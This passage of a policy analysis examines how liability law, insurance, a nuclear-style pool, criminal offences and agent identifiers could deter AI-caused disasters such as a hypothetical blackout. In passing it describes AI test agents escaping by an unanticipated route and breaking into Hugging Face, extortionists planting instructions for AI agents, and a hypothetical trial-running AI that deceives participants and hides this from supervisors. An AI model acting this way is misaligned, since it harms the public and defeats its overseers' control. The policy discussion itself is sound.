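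There is more reason for optimism about deterring the biggest developers, because they are few, easy to identify and rich enough to pay for many disasters. After the Hugging Face break-in, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about it, according to Axios. If a company of that size causes a few billion dollars of harm, attribution and inability to pay are minor problems, and the uncertainty is mostly about proving fault.

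That could change if developers moved dangerous work into smaller companies. Marchand describes research by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who found that the number of small firms in hazardous industries rose by roughly 20 per cent when American workers gained stronger rights to sue over hazardous chemicals. Other legal changes at the time may explain some of this. More recently, *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that low-revenue American oil and gas wells were especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue. The wells produced similar amounts after the transfer, but the new owners were less likely to plug them. A large AI developer could likewise license its model to a thinly funded company that sells control-room agents, and leave that company to face the families' claims.

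Even in a rich company, decision-makers may not expect to bear the cost themselves. The increase in pollution that Akey and Appel found came mainly from firms whose executive pay rewarded risk-taking. A manager who earns a bonus for saving $2 million this year will probably have left the company before a 1 in 1,000 disaster occurs.

People may avoid unpredictable agents even without any threat from the law. An extortionist needs to control the damage, and an agent that blacks out the wrong city could ruin the plan or expose the extortionist. In the written-instruction experiments of Köbis and colleagues, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future. But their task was to report dice rolls or earnings, and people who cannot break into a power company by themselves do not have that alternative. Unpredictability is also a weak deterrent for careless companies,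 because most of the harm falls on others. Even if a blackout wiped out the grid company with $200 million, its expected loss would be only $200,000 a year.

A more serious objection is that courts could overcorrect and hold companies liable too easily. Suppose again that supervision halves the annual chance of a blackout from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and that courts make a careless company pay for 30 per cent of the blackouts it causes. If courts never blame a careful company, supervision saves $3 million in expected damages, which is more than its $2 million cost. If angry juries blame careful companies just as often as careless ones, supervision saves only $1.5 million, and the company has no financial reason to pay for it. Blaming careful companies can therefore weaken deterrence as well as being unfair.

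Heavy liability can also drive out useful businesses. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* that making companies prove they can pay may exclude some that have few assets but do more good than harm. A small firm whose agents detect failing transformers might prevent many blackouts and still be unable to show that it could pay for the damage from one. This is a good reason to match liability to the danger and to the care a company takes, but it does little to justify letting the firm connect its agent to the grid's switches on the understanding that somebody else will pay.

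### Who has the least to fear

Unclear responsibility mainly encourages people who attack for money and can hide, such as extortionists who plant instructions for AI agents or run models without safeguards. Longer prison sentences would probably not make up for the small chance of catching them. Unclear responsibility does little to encourage a user who openly orders a blackout through an account in their own name, because their guilt is plain and the evidence is on the developer's servers.

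The largest developers have good reason to worry about a disaster they could pay for, provided that victims can get evidence of what went wrong. Once the damage exceeds what they could pay, they have much less reason to worry about each further increase in scale, even though those disasters would do the most harm.

Deterrence is probably weakest for small, careless deployers. Such a company does not want to hurt anyone, so its managers are unlikely to go to prison unless they were reckless or grossly negligent. It can blame the developer's model for the harm, and it can lose only what it owns. The grid company with $200 million is in this position. It would save $2 million in each year without a blackout, so it would need about a hundred such years to save as much as one blackout could make it lose.

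## Legal rules proposed to restore deterrence

The Trump administration has embraced legal liability to enforce AI safety, and disputes over who pays are likely to follow, as Eastland reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). Legislators, scholars and lawyers have proposed several rules that would partly settle who pays, each addressing different weaknesses and putting the burden on different people.

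| Rule | Weak link it addresses | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Proof of fault | Developers |
| Punitive damages after near misses | Sheer scale | Mainly developers |
| Compulsory insurance | Inability to pay | Developers, deployers or both |
| A nuclear-style pool | Proof of fault, division and inability to pay | One designated company first, then its whole industry |
| An offence of releasing a dangerous system | Inability to pay, because a prison sentence does not depend on wealth | Managers and their companies |
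| Agent identifiers and secure records | Attribution and proof of fault | Developers and deployers, at some cost to users' privacy |

### Strict liability for developers

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised Illinois's SB 3444, worked on his own liability bills with legislators in New York and Rhode Island, according to Munis. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would make a developer liable for an injury, however careful the developer had been, under two conditions. First, the AI system did something that would be negligence, an intentional civil wrong or a crime if a sane adult did it. Second, neither the user nor any intermediary that modified the system intended that conduct or caused it through negligence.

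The bill would address the agent's lack of a guilty mind by having courts presume that the system had whatever state of mind a person would have had when acting the same way. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is narrower, covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train and only injuries to people who were not using the model. Neither bill has become law. The Rhode Island bill failed in the 2026 session (Castro, *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI*, 2026), and BillTrack50 listed the New York bill as still in committee in January 2026.

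These bills would help most in version D of the blackout, if the grid company had been careful, because the families would not have to show what better testing would have found. In version B, the grid company was negligent, and it may count as an intermediary if it built the software that connected the model to the switches. The strict rule would then not apply to the developer, and the families would have only an ordinary negligence claim against the developer and a claim against a grid company that owns $200 million. The New York bill has a similar problem, because the developer escapes strict liability if an intermediary could reasonably have anticipated the conduct. It would be better to keep the developer liable to the victims and let it recover money from the grid company, which is closer to the EU directive's approach.

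The Rhode Island bill could reduce some developers' liability. It would give a developer an absolute defence if its system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, and that defence would also defeat claims under existing law. The equivalent defence in the New York bill applies only to strict liability claims.

Gilrein (2026), writing for the technology trade group TechNet, is mostly wrong to say that strict liability, which applies regardless of care, "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". A developer that has to pay for every blackout its model causes saves money on each one it prevents, so it would still buy $20 million of testing that avoided $100 million of harm. Weil argues that strict liability gives developers more reason to do safety research than negligence law does, because negligence law requires only well-established precautions.

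Gilrein also objects that strict liability is meant for inherently dangerous activities, not for a general-purpose technology. Weil answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that strict liability discourages innovation only where the risks exceed the benefits, and that governments can subsidise AI that benefits the public. But some useful products will disappear unless the subsidies roughly match the benefits that developers cannot charge for.

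Strict liability also depends on finding a defendant who can be made to pay. A court in Rhode Island can do little to a foreign developer with no American assets. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but concedes that it may not be feasible. Under the bill, anyone who fine-tunes an open model counts as a developer, and that person could be an anonymous hobbyist with no money.

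### Damages for disasters that nearly happened

Compensation rules cannot make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupts it or destroys the courts. Weil proposes charging the company for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages, meaning damages beyond what the victim lost.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants as punitive damages, giving each $20 million on top of compensation.

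Not every accident reveals the same danger. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, therefore gives a formula for each victim's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- **S** is the victim's punitive damages.
- **N** is the expected harm from disasters too large for the company to pay for.
- **CP** is the victim's own compensation, and **CT** is the total expected harm that the company could pay for.
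- **EP** measures how closely the victim's kind of injury is connected to the risk of disaster. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2.
- **EA** is the average of this measure over all the harm the company could pay for.

Suppose an agent sold to grid companies causes $10 million of harm before its developer withdraws it. Half comes from short blackouts that nobody authorised and half from incorrect bills. Releasing the agent also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, so N is $100 million. If EP is 0.9 for the blackouts and 0.1 for the bills, EA is 0.5.

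| Victim | CP | CP / CT | EP / EA | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone hurt in a blackout | $50,000 | 0.5% | 1.8 | $900,000 |
| Someone who received incorrect bills | $50,000 | 0.5% | 0.2 | $100,000 |

With 100 victims of each kind, the punitive damages add up to $100 million, the full cost of the risk.

CT is ambiguous because Weil defines it as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did. The two differ if the accidents were unlikely. If the accidents had only a 1 in 10 chance of happening, a court that used the actual harm would make the developer pay $100 million one time in ten. That averages $10 million, a tenth of the risk the developer imposed. To charge for the whole risk, the court would have to award $1 billion.

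US law is a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal. Weil acknowledges that American courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and that they dislike awards many times larger than the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the multiple in Weil's example is 200. The Court had upheld a larger multiple in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), allowing $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. State legislators could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they cannot remove the constitutional limit.

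Estimating N would also be difficult. Weil suggests that specialists test whether the model could cause each kind of catastrophe and how likely it would be to. A jury that chose a probability of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 100,000 would increase the damages tenfold. Weil argues that any policy on catastrophic risk relies on such estimates, and that a jury knows more than a regulator did beforehand because it has seen how the system failed. But his own rule limits this advantage, because the estimate should reflect what a reasonable developer would have known at the time. Experts can use the accident to decide which dangers to examine, but not to raise their estimate of the odds.

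A developer might also respond by eliminating small, visible accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and says it is why the formula must give heavy weight to EP. This weighting helps only if there are accidents to judge, and an agent that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would produce no near misses. Weil concedes that his approach works badly when such warnings are unlikely.

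### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. A developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead. The company would therefore bear the cost of a risk when it took it, not only after a disaster. But a company that will never have to pay for a blackout has no liability to insure, so insurance probably won't work without liability, as Weil and Arnold warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025).

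Suppose the grid company is strictly liable and must insure against the whole $5 billion cost of a blackout. If supervision halves the annual risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, the fair premium falls from $10 million to $5 million. Supervision costs $2 million, so the company would pay for it even though it owns only $200 million. This depends on the insurer checking that someone is supervising the agent. If the insurer charged every company the same premium, insurance would weaken the incentive to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard.

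The company would also struggle to find an insurer. Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure exclusion could rule out a claim over the blackout. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, estimates that no business can buy more than about $20 billion of cover commercially. For AI catastrophes, he expects insurers to offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars and to charge 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout each year, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million.

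Anthropic, a leading AI developer, disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing that its insurance might not cover a catastrophic incident and that insurers may lack the capacity to cover one (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers withdrawing from AI risks and proposes government measures to build up the insurance market.

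Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to insure, for at least $2 billion each, against named catastrophes that insurers could not exclude. He argues that requiring many companies to buy about $100 million of cover, and letting insurers write their own exclusions, would achieve little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would use "captives", insurance companies that they own. He would also ban captives that insure only their parent company.

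Ordinary insurers would probably refuse cover, so Trout wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers did not, governments could force the insurance industry to provide cover jointly. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual that would also enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Each developer would then have a financial reason to care about its competitors' mistakes. Trout warns, however, that under negligence law a single insurer for the whole industry might prefer low safety standards, because its customers could more easily prove they had met them. He therefore favours combining insurance with strict liability.

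Insurers have little experience with AI harm to base their prices on. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the American government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. The paper proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks, which would at least show how far insurers' estimates differ.

Trout's plan would do little about small, careless deployers, because it covers only developers. Requiring deployers to carry $100 million of insurance too would bring in the grid company, but would cover only 2 per cent of the losses from a $5 billion blackout. Governments could require foreign developers to insure before selling to local customers, but could not impose that condition on someone who downloads a free model and runs it at home.

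### The nuclear precedent

The United States has combined several of these ideas since 1957 in the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that a reactor's owner must assume all liability for damage to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, give up most of its legal defences. Victims do not have to work out whether the operator or a supplier made the mistake, because the same cover pays in either case.

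The money comes in layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, about $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 per cent more | About $0.8 billion |
| Anything above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

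The first layer of nuclear insurance cost an average single-reactor site only about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The second layer has never been used. If it were, owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount could take nearly seven years.

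The main attraction of copying this system is that victims would know whom to claim from and money would be available. SB 3444, by comparison, would have protected developers without creating a fund for victims. A shared pool can also lead companies to watch one another. Trout notes that the pool insuring American reactors employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find.

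The cap is harder to defend. The Fukushima disaster in 2011 caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents.

Weil thinks the nuclear model, with its cap on liability, would suit AI poorly. He argues that regulators can make up for the deterrence the cap removes at nuclear plants because they know how to make the plants safe, but that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He considers the model sensible only for someone who cares mainly about compensation. Trout replies that a high enough cap would reduce deterrence only slightly, because companies probably don't take more care as their potential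 losses rise beyond some level.

A $16.3 billion liability cap would not affect a grid company that can lose only $200 million, but it would greatly weaken the incentive for a developer worth hundreds of billions to prevent larger disasters. A shared pool without a cap on the responsible company's own liability would preserve that incentive and keep much of the benefit for victims.

It is also unclear who would take the place of the plant operator. A nuclear operator controls most of what can go wrong at its plant, while control over an agent is divided. The developer would have less reason to fix a fault that endangers fifty customers if all claims went to the grid company, and the grid company would have less reason to install a manual lock if they all went to the developer. The pool would also have fewer contributors. Six developers would each have to pay $2.5 billion to raise the $15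 billion that American reactor owners spread over 95 reactors.

### An offence of releasing a dangerous system

Damages do not deter a manager who will have changed jobs before they have to be paid, but a criminal charge might. After the Hugging Face break-in, the law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed to a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990. The basic offence in section 1 requires an intention to gain unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have had that intention. In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the firm asks whether it should be a crime to "negligently or recklessly release" a system capable of causing real-world cyber harm.

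The Act's more serious offences cover recklessness about damage, but the person must still know that their actions are unauthorised. The American hacking statute presents much the same obstacle.

Punishing people for creating a danger has precedent. The *Model Penal Code* makes it a crime to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody gets hurt. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires businesses to protect the public's health and safety as far as is reasonably practicable, and a breach is an offence even if it causes no accident. The grid company might already be guilty under that Act for running its agent unsupervised. The gap in existing law is clearer for harm to computers and data, because these two rules cover only danger to people.

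Making it an offence to run an AI agent unsupervised could make punishment much more certain, because prosecutors would not have to wait for a disaster. Suppose an unsupervised agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a blackout, and prosecutors convict the managers in half of such cases. A manager's annual risk of conviction is then 0.05 per cent. If inspectors visited one company in 20 each year and could prove the offence wherever they found an unsupervised agent, the risk would be 5 per cent, a hundred times higher. Since research suggests that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, modest penalties might be enough.

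An offence limited to "release" would not cover the incident that prompted the question, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face and had not released them. Because almost any capable model could cause some cyber harm, the offence would also have to be defined by an unjustified danger, such as testing hacking agents with a known route to the internet, rather than by a dangerous capability.

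Choosing the level of fault is difficult too. If the offence requires recklessness, managers benefit from not hearing about problems. If ordinary negligence is enough, an engineer could go to prison for a mistake that many competent people would have made. Gross negligence is a reasonable compromise for individuals, with fines for companies whose fault is less serious. Even then, fear of prosecution could lead staff to hide incidents that other developers need to know about. Legislators could reduce that risk by treating a prompt report as a reason for leniency.

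This offence, like that of bypassing safeguards, would be hardest to enforce against people abroad. It could discourage a local company from publishing a dangerous model's weights, but a conviction after publication would not remove the copies.

### Identifying agents and keeping records

None of these rules helps much if investigators cannot find out whose agent caused the harm. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

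One remedy would be to have each agent attach a digitally signed identifier to its requests, much like a number plate. A website could check that the signature was genuine without learning the deployer's name, which a registry would disclose only to investigators with legal authority. A power company could refuse any request without an identifier, and if an identified agent did harm, investigators could start with the deployer's name.

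Secure records would show what the agent had been told and what it did. In one common method, a computer calculates a short fingerprint of each log entry and stores it in the next entry. Altering an entry later changes its fingerprint, so it no longer matches the stored copy. The company also has to deposit recent fingerprints with an outsider, since otherwise it could rewrite the whole chain. This method reveals altered records but can't reveal events the company never logged. Yao's proposal to hold missing logs against the company would address those omissions.

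Better attribution could deter some attackers, though perhaps not enough. The extortionist in the earlier example stood to gain $1 million and faced an expected penalty of $500,000. If better records doubled the share of extortionists whom investigators identified, the expected penalty would rise to $1 million, which only equals the gain.

Logs, permanent identifiers and a registry would all reduce privacy. A personal agent's log might contain medical questions, bank details and messages from friends who never agreed to be recorded. A permanent identifier would let websites track someone's agent, and a government could use the registry to find its critics. Changing the identifier regularly would make tracking harder, and a company could keep the log encrypted and give outsiders only its cryptographic fingerprints. It also makes sense to require much more of an agent that controls a power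 grid than of one that books restaurants. Deleting records sooner would protect privacy further, but planted instructions can take effect months after somebody wrote them, when the records needed to trace them might be gone.

Identifiers work best for people who don't intend to break the law. Someone who runs an open model at home can leave the identifier off, or copy another agent's if the signature isn't well protected. An agent that breaks into a website doesn't request access, so turning away unidentified visitors would not stop it. The Hugging Face agents got out by a route that OpenAI had not anticipated, and that route might have bypassed any system that labelled their traffic. OpenAI's internal records were more useful, though someone had to review them.

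### People who do not care about the consequences

All of these rules deter only people who have something to lose, so they cannot deter Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Someone who expects to die in an attack will not be deterred by larger damages, higher insurance premiums or quick identification by the police.

The rules can still push companies to obstruct such people. An insurer could, for instance, refuse to cover a developer whose model helps people make biological weapons. The law then works only indirectly, by giving companies a reason to provide the safeguards that stop an attacker. Weil, who wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, accepts that some direct regulation of open models may be justified. He also thinks developers may need government help to protect their models from hostile states.

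If an attacker can obtain a dangerous model without safeguards and run it on their own computer, no company can refuse to help them. Governments and companies would have to prevent the harm in other ways, such as keeping the most dangerous models from becoming public or stopping the attack before it succeeds.
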